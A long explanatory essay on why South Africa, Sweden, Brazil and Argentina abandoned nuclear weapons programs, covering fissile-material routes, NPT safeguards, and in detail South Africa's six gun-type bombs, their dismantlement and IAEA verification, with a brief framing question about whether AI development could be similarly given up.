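# Nuclear weapons programs abandoned by South Africa, Sweden, Brazil and Argentina

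## What a nuclear weapons program needs, and how far each country got

South Africa, Sweden, Brazil and Argentina each worked toward the ability to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War, then stopped. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden prepared for more than twenty years to build a bomb but never decided to do so. Brazil and Argentina ran secret programs to enrich uranium and later opened their plants to each other's inspectors. Scholars use the term "nuclear reversal" for a state's decision to stop, shelve or dismantle a weapons effort.

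Countries often give up the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons program, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Nine of those ten still have them; the exception is South Africa. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, argues in the magazine Asterisk that such forecasts failed mainly because most governments, including many that could have built the bomb, weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it.

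Could anyone abandon artificial intelligence as these four countries abandoned their nuclear weapons programs? The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that researchers give up technologies they judged too dangerous. But states run nuclear weapons programs, while competing companies in several countries do most of the leading AI research. Whether the nuclear cases are a guide for AI depends on what made stopping possible in the four countries, which depends on what each had to stop.

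### Two routes to fissile material

The core of a nuclear bomb is fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It cannot be mined in this form. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter variant, or isotope, that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant must separate them by their small difference in mass, over many stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 as highly enriched uranium (HEU), but weapons normally use about 90%.

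The other route uses a reactor. When uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Operators then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. Fuel that stays in the reactor for long builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a worse weapon, so a state that wants bombs takes the fuel out early. Reactors cooled and moderated with heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) suit this purpose well because they can run on natural uranium and some can change fuel without shutting down.

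*Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) notes that an enrichment plant is easier to hide than a reactor, because satellites can pick out a reactor's buildings, cooling towers and waste heat. But plutonium makes a lighter bomb. The US Department of Energy has stated that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for an explosive device, while unofficial estimates for highly enriched uranium are around 12 kg. South Africa took the uranium route. Sweden planned on plutonium because it considered enrichment too difficult and expensive. Across ten countries, Grape and colleagues found that the choice of route depended more on foreign relations, meaning who was willing to sell or share the technology, than on uranium deposits or the need for secrecy.

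### Why the material is harder to get than the design

The Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb program, spent about 80% of its money on producing fissile material, and roughly half of the total on enrichment alone. Designing the weapons took some of the best physicists alive but cost less. Later programs could start from physics that was already public, but they still had to build plants to produce the fissile material.

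The IAEA's planning figures give a sense of the proportions. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal bomb parts, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else:

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or HEU compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU still inside used fuel | 1–3 months |
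| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

A state that already has the metal can thus make the parts in about a week, but getting the metal takes years. The agency also sets a "significant quantity", the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, which is one reason they exceed the amounts in a finished core.

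Fissile material is a convenient measure of progress because outsiders can estimate how much a plant makes, but a usable arsenal requires more. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) lists four other requirements: a working warhead, a means of delivery, military units able to handle the weapons, and a policy for them. A country need not acquire these in a fixed order. In 1977, Soviet and American officials discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any HEU.

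### The same plants make fuel and bombs

Enrichment plants and reactors can serve both civilian and military purposes. Enriching uranium to the few percent that most power reactors use takes most of the separation work needed to make weapons uranium. Any reactor that burns uranium fuel also produces some plutonium. Submarine reactors have historically used uranium enriched to between 50% and 97%, according to Grape and colleagues, so a navy that wants nuclear submarines has its own reason to enrich uranium. South Africa's enrichment work began as a plan to sell its uranium at a higher price.

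*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that civilian nuclear power adds technical capacity but points to two political effects that work against weapons. Other countries are more likely to detect a weapons effort that runs alongside a power program, and sanctions do its government more harm. Both effects depend on other states watching and being willing to act, so they partly result from nonproliferation policy.

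### Safeguards and the treaty's exchange

Since it is hard to tell a plant's purpose from its equipment, the international system tracks the nuclear material. The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that none of it has been diverted to weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install surveillance equipment and take samples. They aim to detect a missing significant quantity in time for other states to react. How quickly they must detect it depends partly on the conversion times in the table above.

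The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made safeguards part of an exchange. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five agree not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, it keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy and to a share in the technology. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

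South Africa, Brazil and Argentina stayed outside the NPT until the 1990s. A country outside the treaty could accept safeguards on a particular reactor, typically because the foreign supplier insisted, and run other plants without inspection. Brazil's armed forces could therefore work on enrichment in secret without breaking a safeguards agreement.

Membership has since become almost universal, but inspection still has limits. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements that year. Of these, 137 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

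### Latency and the "peaceful nuclear explosive"

The NPT forbids its non-nuclear members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but it does not define manufacture. Levite and Dalton point out that a member can therefore enrich uranium to high levels, under inspection, and remain within the rules. The result is latency, which means having the material, plants and skills to build a weapon without having built one. Japan, which has had plutonium reprocessing since the 1970s, could probably produce a weapon within months, though there is little public evidence that it plans to. Levite and Dalton use "latency" more narrowly, for capacity that builds up as a by-product of peaceful work. They call building that capacity deliberately "hedging", which can look the same to outsiders for years.

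Mattiacci and Jones modeled statistically how states move between pursuing, acquiring and abandoning nuclear weapons, and found that latency makes both pursuit and reversal more likely. A plausible reason for the effect on reversal is that a government that could restart easily loses less by stopping.

Peaceful nuclear explosives were another source of ambiguity for countries outside the NPT. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments seriously considered using nuclear blasts for civil engineering, such as digging canals. The NPT promised its members the benefits of such explosions at low cost, and the IAEA drew up guidelines for observing them. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement for a nuclear-weapon-free Latin America, went further and permitted peaceful explosions, including "explosions which involve devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons".

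That clause reflects the difficulty that the device is the same whatever its purpose. The NPT bars members without nuclear weapons from building either weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices", but countries outside the treaty could pursue a bomb and describe it as an engineering tool. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. South Africa approved a peaceful-explosives program in 1971, and Brazil dug two test shafts, presumably also described as being for peaceful explosions.

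### Three ways of giving up

South Africa built finished nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Inspectors could then compare its highly enriched uranium (HEU) with the production records.

Sweden had reactors, laboratories, plans and trained people, but its governments put off the decision to build a bomb until the option had largely lapsed. As a result, there is no dismantled bomb to examine and no single order that dates the end of the program.

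The programs that Brazil and Argentina closed included sensitive plants outside safeguards, but whether either government ever intended to build a weapon is still disputed. Lists of reversals tend to obscure this. The Washington Institute's *The Prospects for Nuclear 'Roll Back' in Iran* (2004), for example, puts all four countries among nine cases of "roll-back". Ariel Levite, a former official of Israel's atomic energy commission, is more doubtful about such lists. His *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) argues that intelligence agencies, and many scholars after them, saw an intention to build weapons where there was little or none. If that is true of Argentina, its "reversal" is weaker evidence for any theory of why states give up the bomb, because Argentina had less to give up.

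None of these endings is strictly permanent. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, calls irreversibility a fiction in *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* because a country that built weapons from scratch once can do it again.

### The four programs side by side

| | South Africa | Sweden | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years active | 1971–1990 | 1946–1969 | 1976–1990 | 1978–1990 |
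| Responsible bodies | Atomic Energy Board; later Armscor, the state arms company | FOA, the defense research agency; AB Atomenergi, the civilian nuclear company | National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) | Branches of the armed forces |
| Furthest point reached | Six bombs | Able to build weapons within a few years | Secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu | Secret enrichment; two test shafts |
| Ended | Order to dismantle, 26 February 1990 | No single order; signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 | Joint declaration with Brazil, 28 November 1990 | Joint declaration with Argentina, 28 November 1990 |
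| Joined the NPT | 10 July 1991 | Ratified 9 January 1970 | 10 February 1995 | 1998 |

The years active follow Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006), which dates a program from the year the highest decision maker authorised it to the year that person ended it. The assessment of Sweden comes from Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). The treaty dates for South Africa and Sweden come from *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) States Parties* (2009), a US government list. Those for Argentina come from the Dutch government's treaty database, and those for Brazil come from PNND, a network of parliamentarians.

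The starting years are somewhat uncertain. For secret programs, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which suspicious activity visibly increased, so 1976 for Argentina reflects a military government's new plants and appointments rather than any known order to build a bomb. South Africa's 1971 is the year a minister permitted research into supposedly peaceful nuclear explosives; IAEA safeguards officials date the turn to weapons to around 1974. The end dates also vary a little between accounts. Robichaud dates the dismantling of South Africa's bombs to 1989, but President F. W. de Klerk only halted production that November, and the order to dismantle came three months later.

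### Four conditions

Four conditions recur in explanations of these outcomes. Several often held in the same country at the same time, so it is hard to tell from any one case which ones mattered.

Centralised control means a single government owned the material and plants and employed the people, so its leader could order an end to the work. Control is weaker where several agencies run separate projects, or where one can continue without the leader's knowledge.

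Regime change means that the people who built the program lost power to others with less stake in it. The Washington Institute links the end of Argentina's and Brazil's programs to the move from military to civilian rule.

A security guarantee is a stronger state's open or implied promise to defend another state, which then has less need for its own bomb. Sweden was officially neutral and had no treaty guaranteeing its defense, but Levite and Dalton write that the United States tacitly committed to protecting it under the American nuclear umbrella.

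In a regional bargain, neighbors or rivals give up their programs together, and each gets a way to check on the other. Argentina and Brazil did this through ABACC, the joint agency they founded in 1991 to inspect nuclear material in both countries.

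## South Africa: why six bombs were built and then dismantled

South Africa had no ally bound to defend it and no neighbor with a nuclear program to give up in exchange for its own. Its head of government controlled the nuclear work directly, with advice from a few ministers and agency heads. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* puts the number of experts in the program at about a thousand, fewer than ten of whom oversaw all of it. The National Party, which had imposed apartheid, built the bombs, then dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, more than two years before the election that removed it from power.

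Most of the evidence comes from insiders. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, gave a detailed official account. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993) has three authors with different loyalties: J. W. de Villiers, chairman of the same corporation; Roger Jardine of the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement then about to take power; and the American scholar Mitchell Reiss. Officials shredded most of the program's papers, so historians often have to weigh participants' memories against each other.

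### From selling uranium to enriching it

For two decades after the Second World War, South Africa sold uranium to the United States and Britain for their weapons programs. The Americans supplied a research reactor, Safari-1, which came under IAEA safeguards in 1965. They also sent about 100 kg of weapon-grade fuel for it over the next ten years, according to a 1994 account by David Albright for the Institute for Science and International Security. (Albright later wrote a book on the program, *Revisiting South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2016), with Andrea Stricker.)

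Historians disagree about how much this help contributed to the bomb. According to MacKinnon's (2025) review, Robin Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) treats American technical assistance as the main route to the arsenal. Albright gives more credit to South African engineers, who spent years on trial and error before their enrichment plant worked. The two views are compatible if the engineers who built the plant owed their skills to foreign training.

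South African scientists largely developed their own enrichment process. They mixed hydrogen with uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that becomes a gas when heated, and blew the mixture at high speed into a small fixed tube. As the gas spiralled along the tube, the heavier uranium-238 tended to leave at the side, while gas slightly richer in uranium-235 left at the end. Each tube separated very little of the uranium-235, so the plant needed a long chain of stages. By the end of 1967, the method worked in the laboratory at Pelindaba, the nuclear research center near Pretoria.

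Prime Minister John Vorster told Parliament in July 1970 that South Africa would build a pilot uranium enrichment plant, later called the Y-Plant. He stressed its peaceful purpose and offered to accept safeguards on certain conditions. Stumpf accepts that South Africa pursued enrichment for commercial reasons, but Albright writes that this explanation hid the plant's real purpose. The first stages were running by the end of 1974, and the plant produced its first highly enriched uranium (HEU) in January 1978.

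South Africa began work on a nuclear explosive before it had any fissile material. In 1971 the minister of mines approved research into nuclear explosives for mining and construction. A small team moved to an explosives and propellant factory in the Cape, whose managers may not have known what the team was doing. In May 1974 the team fired a scale model of a bomb mechanism with a dummy projectile. Vorster then approved the development of a full device and an underground test site.

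Participants disagree about when the program's aim became military. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the program, dated the decision to 1974, as did de Villiers. Stumpf dates it to 1977, and Armscor, the state arms company, to 1978. In *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (2019), van Wyk and Möser cite a defense memorandum of March 1975 that called for steps to guard against a nuclear threat to the country. This suggests the armed forces were already thinking about nuclear weapons while the project was still officially peaceful, though it does not show what Vorster intended.

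By then the government felt much less secure. Portugal's colonial rule in Angola and Mozambique collapsed after a coup in Lisbon in 1974, and Soviet-backed Cuban troops arrived in Angola the next year. South African forces entered the Angolan war with secret American encouragement, but Congress cut off American support while they were still fighting.

### The Kalahari test site

By 1977 the Atomic Energy Board had sunk two shafts, 216 and 385 meters deep, in the Kalahari desert. The cover story was drilling for water, which local farmers did not believe. The board planned a "cold" test that August, using a complete device with a core of depleted uranium, which could not produce a nuclear explosion. The exercise would have rehearsed a real test planned for 1978.

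Soviet satellites photographed the site in July, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about it on 6 August. Twelve days later the American ambassador warned the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that a test would have "the most serious consequences" for relations between the two countries. Botha denied everything and asked for proof, and the Americans produced photographs. France threatened to cut off fuel for Koeberg, a nuclear power station being built near Cape Town. Carter cared more about stopping the test than about getting a confession, and he wrote in the margin of a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans if it let them save face.

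Vorster called off the test, and his government promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of foreign pressure on South Africa, the country's leaders never meant to keep the promise. The title comes from Andre Buys, who later led Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy. He recalled thinking that if the country was going to be punished anyway, it might as well be guilty. Soon afterwards he asked the defense minister, P. W. Botha (no relation to Pik), whether the government wanted actual weapons or only the ability to make them, and was told that it wanted weapons.

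The study explains this with coercive assurance, the idea that a government gives in to a threat only if it believes the punishment will stop once it complies. South African leaders took American threats seriously, but they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. They had some reason to think so. Before the crisis, the United States had already stopped supplying fuel for Safari-1, and in June 1977 the IAEA's board had taken away South Africa's seat with a resolution that attacked apartheid. In 1978 the US Congress barred nuclear exports to countries outside the NPT, and the United States refused to supply fuel for Koeberg as well, even though both Safari-1 and Koeberg were under safeguards.

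Stumpf thinks these refusals lost the Americans what little influence they had. He had reason to say so, since he ran the organisation that suffered most from them, but US State Department officials reached much the same conclusion at the time. They wrote that the South African government considered the United States unreliable on fuel and saw Congress and the administration as hostile. The fuel cutoff also gave the Y-Plant a civilian use, since it now had to make Safari's fuel.

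### A plan to reveal the bomb in a crisis

The government adopted a nuclear strategy in April 1978, according to Stumpf, although some accounts put the formal approval in October. It had three phases:

1. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If an enemy threatened South African territory, for example Cuban forces advancing from Angola, it would privately tell the United States or other powers about the weapons.
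3. If they still did not step in, it would announce the weapons publicly or explode one underground.

The plan was meant to obtain, through pressure, the security guarantee that South Africa lacked. In January 1977 Carter's national security adviser had told Pik Botha that the United States would never intervene on behalf of a white minority government, even against communists. P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in 1978, believed a nuclear explosion would change American minds: "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running."

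It is doubtful that this would have worked. In a 1988 paper, South Africa's foreign ministry warned that the superpowers might respond to a public announcement with a pre-emptive attack. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers and found confusion about what the weapons were for. He also judged that the threat to the country was remote and that nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it.

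Every official who has spoken about the program insists that the apartheid government never intended to drop a bomb on anyone, but Jardine and many others in the ANC thought it would have used the weapons against black Africans to preserve white rule. The strategy never went beyond its first phase, so neither view was tested.

### Six devices and part of a seventh

In July 1979 P. W. Botha approved a plan for seven weapons and gave Armscor the job of building them. The nuclear agency kept the enrichment plant and the theoretical work. Armscor built a windowless factory, the Circle building, deep inside a vehicle-testing site near Pretoria, where the only sign at the turnoff read "Workshop".

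Armscor chose the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, the gun-type bomb. Its uranium sits in two parts, each too small to sustain a chain reaction. A propellant charge drives one part down a barrel into the other, and together they are large enough to explode. The design is reliable enough to use without a full test, but it needs much more uranium than an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. Albright reports a preliminary estimate that the uranium in seven gun-type devices would have been enough for fourteen implosion weapons.

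Each device contained about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, weighed about a metric ton and was 1.8 meters long. Its estimated yield was 10 to 18 kilotons, similar to the Hiroshima bomb. The first device used uranium enriched to only about 80%, which would have roughly halved its yield.

The supply of highly enriched uranium (HEU) determined how fast South Africa could build bombs. An uncontrolled chemical reaction shut down the Y-Plant in August 1979, and the plant did not produce HEU again until July 1981. Over its lifetime, it made about 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80%, enough for seven devices, which would have needed about 385 kg.

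One of the six was never a usable weapon. The nuclear agency built it in 1978 for an underground test and loaded it with HEU in November 1979. A prototype that an aircraft could carry followed in 1982, in April according to Armscor and in December according to Stumpf. Armscor's engineers finished the first model that met their own safety and reliability standards in August 1987, and they completed three more before the program ended. Armscor had also made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. NTI, a nonproliferation organisation, describes all six as deliverable by air, but Albright, citing the IAEA, says the first device never was.

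The date when the first device received its uranium also bears on whether South Africa tested a bomb in 1979. On 22 September that year, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. Stumpf argues that South Africa could not have caused it because it had no loaded device until November. This timing makes a South African bomb unlikely, although the date comes from South Africa's own records. A panel of scientists appointed by President Carter thought the signal was probably not an explosion, but the CIA and several American laboratories disagreed, and some suspected Israel.

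About 1,000 people worked on the program over its lifetime and about 400 at any one time, according to Foreign Affairs. Armscor's factory employed only about 100 people in the early 1980s, and only 20 of them built the devices. Armscor stored each bomb in a vault as two separate halves. The head of government and three ministers each had to enter their part of a code before both halves could be brought out together.

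Stumpf put the total cost at under 680 million rand, or about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates. Foreign Affairs puts it at about 750 million rand, including the Y-Plant, or less than 0.5% of the defense budget. The ANC did not believe such low figures. The nuclear agency had received 980 million rand in its peak year, and the ANC doubted that all of it had gone to peaceful work.

By the mid-1980s sanctions were hurting the economy, and in September 1985 P. W. Botha's government reviewed the program. It kept the limit of seven weapons and dropped plans to produce plutonium. Stumpf sees this as possibly the first sign of the later reversal. Other evidence suggests that the program was still expanding. In the same review, the government approved new and upgraded buildings for 36 million rand, and the annual budget rose during the decade from about 10 million rand to between 20 and 25 million.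 Armscor's workforce grew to 300. Its engineers planned to replace all seven bombs with better ones by 2000, possibly including missile warheads. They had only just begun moving into the new complex when the program ended.

### How de Klerk decided

In 1988, after a stalemate in southern Angola, South Africa entered talks with Angola and Cuba that the Americans and Soviets helped to broker. The accords reached that December provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave Angola and for South Africa to give up control of Namibia.

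While the talks were under way, the foreign ministry argued against the bomb in a paper dated September 1988, which Van Wyk and Möser found in the diplomatic archives. The ministry asked what target a nuclear weapon could usefully hit in thinly populated Africa, and pointed out that uncertainty about the bomb had not deterred ANC attacks or foreign boycotts. Armscor and the nuclear agency still wanted to keep the program, and Armscor also wanted to bring the weapons to tactical readiness, which went beyond the official strategy.

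P. W. Botha suffered a stroke in January 1989 and resigned in August, and de Klerk succeeded him. Pik Botha, still foreign minister, advised the new president that releasing Nelson Mandela and dismantling the bombs would repair relations with the world. In September, de Klerk told a meeting of senior advisers that South Africa had to give up both apartheid and its nuclear weapons to end its isolation. He asked a committee of officials from Armscor, the Defence Force and the nuclear agency to study the question. In November it recommended dismantling the weapons completely, and he agreed.

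The organizations losing this secret and expensive project resisted less than one might expect. De Klerk remembered that some people in the military and security services disliked ending it, but that nobody argued forcefully against doing so. By 1989, according to van Wyk and Möser, Armscor had become more interested in satellites and conventional weapons, and the nuclear agency favored joining the NPT. The nuclear weapons budget had been growing until then, but the agencies' leaders could see other work for their staff.

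### Taking the bombs apart

The main steps took about three and a half years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1989 | De Klerk tells advisers that the weapons must go |
| November 1989 | He approves the committee's plan |
| 1 February 1990 | The Y-Plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | He signs the order to dismantle |
| July 1990 | Work on the first device begins |
| End of June 1991 | Dismantling is essentially complete |
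| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last HEU leaves Armscor |
| 16 September 1991 | The safeguards agreement takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | The government gives the IAEA its inventory |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells Parliament about the bombs |

Most of these dates come from Stumpf, who ran the process, and some published accounts disagree with him. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) says that the devices were dismantled early in 1990, which is too early. De Klerk's signed order, archived as *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), authorised the work to begin, and the teams then spent several months on safety and security procedures. The armed forces had started preparing slightly before the order. A South Africa Defence Force memorandum dated 31 January, *Programme for Dismantling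 of Weapons* (1990), sets out procedures for removing weapons from the vaults.

Some of the bomb uranium was still at Armscor when South Africa joined the NPT, and the last of it left in September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. Foreign Affairs is therefore wrong to report that the whole process was finished by early July, before the country joined. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) dates the inventory to 10 October, but Stumpf and Foreign Affairs both give 30 October.

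De Klerk chose to have the bombs taken apart one at a time. A faster plan would have destroyed one half of every bomb first, disabling the whole arsenal at once. As Barletta and Ellington explain, the slower plan left South Africa with a nuclear deterrent until the last bomb was gone. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist whom de Klerk appointed to audit the work, thought it would also give the staff time to get used to the decision. They had spent years building the weapons, and de Klerk needed them to destroy the weapons safely.

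Workers removed the uranium from each device, melted it and cast it into ingots. They stored the ingots on shelves that kept them far enough apart to prevent a chain reaction. Trucks took the metal to Pelindaba at night. Armscor at first posted military guards along the road, but withdrew them when local people began asking questions. Once the uranium was gone, workers tore out walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium workshop to remove traces of radioactivity. Some of those involved expected the government would never admit to the program, and they wanted to be able to deny it had existed.

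The state arms industry converted the weapons buildings to commercial production, although on a smaller scale than its managers had hoped.

### Joining the treaty before telling the world

South Africa could have joined the NPT soon after de Klerk's decision, but it waited until July 1991. Möser's interviews, including one with de Klerk, suggest that fear of a backlash from white conservatives was one reason for the delay. De Klerk was already negotiating an end to white rule, and his opponents could have presented the treaty as another surrender.

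The government also pressed for neighboring states to join the NPT first, so that it could present its own accession as a diplomatic success. Möser found that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to persuade those states to sign, as a way of bringing South Africa in. This was the closest the South African case came to a regional bargain. But the neighbors had no weapons programs to give up, and de Klerk had ordered the dismantling well before they signed. Their signatures affected when South Africa joined the treaty but had little to do with its decision to disarm.

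The government told neither the public nor the IAEA about the bombs when it joined the NPT. It had no legal duty to disclose them, because the treaty required an inventory of nuclear material held at the time and did not cover weapons already dismantled. According to Albright, Stumpf said the government kept silent because it feared the kind of confrontational inspections that Iraq was then undergoing, and because political conflict at home made an admission difficult.

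The sanctions and inspections imposed on Iraq cannot explain why the committee advised secrecy in November 1989, although Foreign Affairs gives them as one reason. Iraq did not invade Kuwait until August 1990, and UN weapons inspections there began in 1991. These measures may well have persuaded the government to stay silent when it joined the treaty, but in 1989 it must have had other reasons. The most obvious is domestic politics. Secrecy also suited the plan to keep a working deterrent during the dismantling.

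The government found it harder to keep the program secret after inspectors arrived in November 1991. South Africa had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal, and the inspectors soon suspected where it had come from. Newspapers reported the stock, and from late 1992 the ANC demanded to know whether the government had hidden any of it. De Klerk acknowledged in his speech of 24 March 1993 that the accusations were becoming a campaign. In remarks quoted by Connecticut Public (2017), he recalled thinking, "Let us convince the world we are not playing games." Officials had destroyed most of the bomb components and drawings before the speech, and they destroyed the last papers on the program's policy the day he gave it.

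Outsiders therefore learned of the arsenal only when little of it was left. Dismantling the bombs before disclosing them protected de Klerk from his domestic opponents and kept the designs from anyone who might copy them. It also gave the ANC good reason to doubt the government's account and made the inspectors' work harder.

### Why the government gave the bombs up

The fading military threat made the decision easier. The Cuban withdrawal removed the danger identified in the strategy, and de Klerk told Möser that the changed situation "robbed" possible opponents of their arguments for keeping the weapons. But some of the events often given as causes came too late. De Klerk made his position clear in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November. The Soviet Union did not dissolve until December 1991, after the last bomb had been dismantled, although Foreign Affairs lists its collapse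 among the changes that made the deterrent unnecessary. Only the settlement in Angola and Namibia, and the new Soviet policy behind it, came early enough.

That settlement alone did not end the program either. Work continued for most of 1989, with Armscor still moving into its new buildings, until a new president ended it. Liberman finds some evidence for explanations based on security, rivalry between agencies and foreign economic pressure, but concludes that politicians made the decisive choices, both to build the bombs and to give them up.

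The evidence that de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation is stronger. The foreign ministry made that argument in writing in 1988, before anyone needed to justify the decision to the public, and de Klerk gave the same reason in September 1989. This motive also explains why the previous government had refused to join the NPT. Stumpf writes that officials saw no benefit in joining while apartheid lasted, because other countries would have kept their sanctions. Once de Klerk had decided to negotiate with the ANC, giving up the bomb could help end South Africa's isolation. After the country joined the treaty, the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

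De Klerk also said that he had never believed in the weapons. He called it meaningless to use such a bomb in "what was essentially a bush war", and thought it unspeakable to destroy a neighboring country's city. He made these statements after he had become famous for disarming. Van Wyk and Möser also list him, as minister of mines, as a member of the cabinet committee that directed the program from 1978. If he had doubts then, they did not slow production. His views could change the outcome only once he was president. Möser (2025), in *Disarmament dividend*, also argues that moral conviction was not enough without favorable conditions at home and abroad.

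American pressure stopped the 1977 test but did not stop South Africa from building bombs. After 1981, President Reagan briefly separated the nuclear issue from apartheid, but he also asked for less on the nuclear side, accepting a promise that South Africa would not test without consulting the Americans. He also helped it obtain fuel for Koeberg. In 1986 Congress overrode his veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which put the nuclear and apartheid demands into one law. That year Pik Botha hinted that South Africa might join the NPT with reservations. The American envoy refused any conditions and told him that relief from the wider sanctions would depend on political reform.

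Even so, financial sanctions alone cost South Africa between $15 billion and $27 billion, according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*. Sanctions may have helped bring about the political change that made disarmament worthwhile by adding to the pressure to end apartheid. But this differs from offering to lift sanctions in exchange for giving up the bomb, which Möser concludes can achieve little when a country is under sanctions for several reasons at once.

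*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* argues that white leaders destroyed the bombs so that a black government would not inherit them, and treats the approaching end of apartheid as the main cause of disarmament. Some officials supported this view, including Niel Barnard, who headed the intelligence service. He called the prospect of an ANC government with nuclear weapons an important reason for dismantling them, and worried about Mandela's ties to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Stumpf, however, did not think that de Klerk feared what the ANC would do with the bombs. He thought that handing power to the black majority was already complicated and that nuclear weapons would have made it harder.

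MacKinnon reports that Möser found no evidence of this motive in the archives or his interviews. That may be too strong. Van Wyk and Möser's own 2019 article cites a foreign ministry memorandum from 17 November 1989, the month de Klerk approved the dismantling. According to the memorandum, the nuclear agency wanted South Africa to join the NPT as soon as possible because the ANC might take over the government. This shows that senior officials had the issue in mind, but not that it influenced de Klerk. He never gave it as a reason, though he had little to gain from doing so while negotiating with Mandela. MacKinnon also criticises Möser for neglecting the ANC's records.

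Whatever the motive, South Africa had dismantled its bombs before South Africans of all races voted in April 1994, so the new government did not have to decide whether to keep them. The ANC would probably have given them up. Van Wyk and van Wyk (2024) trace its opposition to nuclear weapons to the early years of its struggle against apartheid, and Mandela said that South Africa must never again build weapons of mass destruction.

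The ANC welcomed the end of the program but objected to the outgoing government making such decisions alone and in secret. In December 1992 it warned that continued secrecy amounted to holding the country hostage to a nuclear threat. When it heard that officials might be trying to sell the bomb uranium abroad before the election, it insisted that a government of national unity take part in any decision. In July 1993 Stumpf assured ANC leaders at Pelindaba that his agency would not sell the uranium during the transition.

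## South Africa: how inspectors checked the dismantlement, and what was kept

When South Africa gave the IAEA its inventory of nuclear material in October 1991, inspectors could check that the list was correct by weighing containers and taking samples. Checking that it was complete was much harder, because they had to look for any uranium missing from it in a country whose enrichment plant had run for about fifteen years without inspection. The government had also told them nothing about its six dismantled bombs.

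The IAEA's member states asked the agency in September 1991 to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete, and in November it appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. According to VERTIC (2021), a research group that specialises in verification, South Africa is still the only country where anyone has tried in practice to check how much fissile material an enrichment program had made outside safeguards. For sixteen months the team looked only for missing uranium. After de Klerk's speech in March 1993, it also had to find out what had happened to the bombs.

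### Reading the enrichment plant's records

Officials had shredded most of the weapons program's papers, but many records survived from the Y-Plant, which made all the uranium for the bombs. The IAEA's 1992 paper *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* describes how the inspection team used them. South Africa first offered only the plant's operating records, which the team said were not enough. The team then obtained the accounting records, figures for electricity use since 1980, and records of imports and of transfers between plants. Some of these records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require a state to keep them for only five years.

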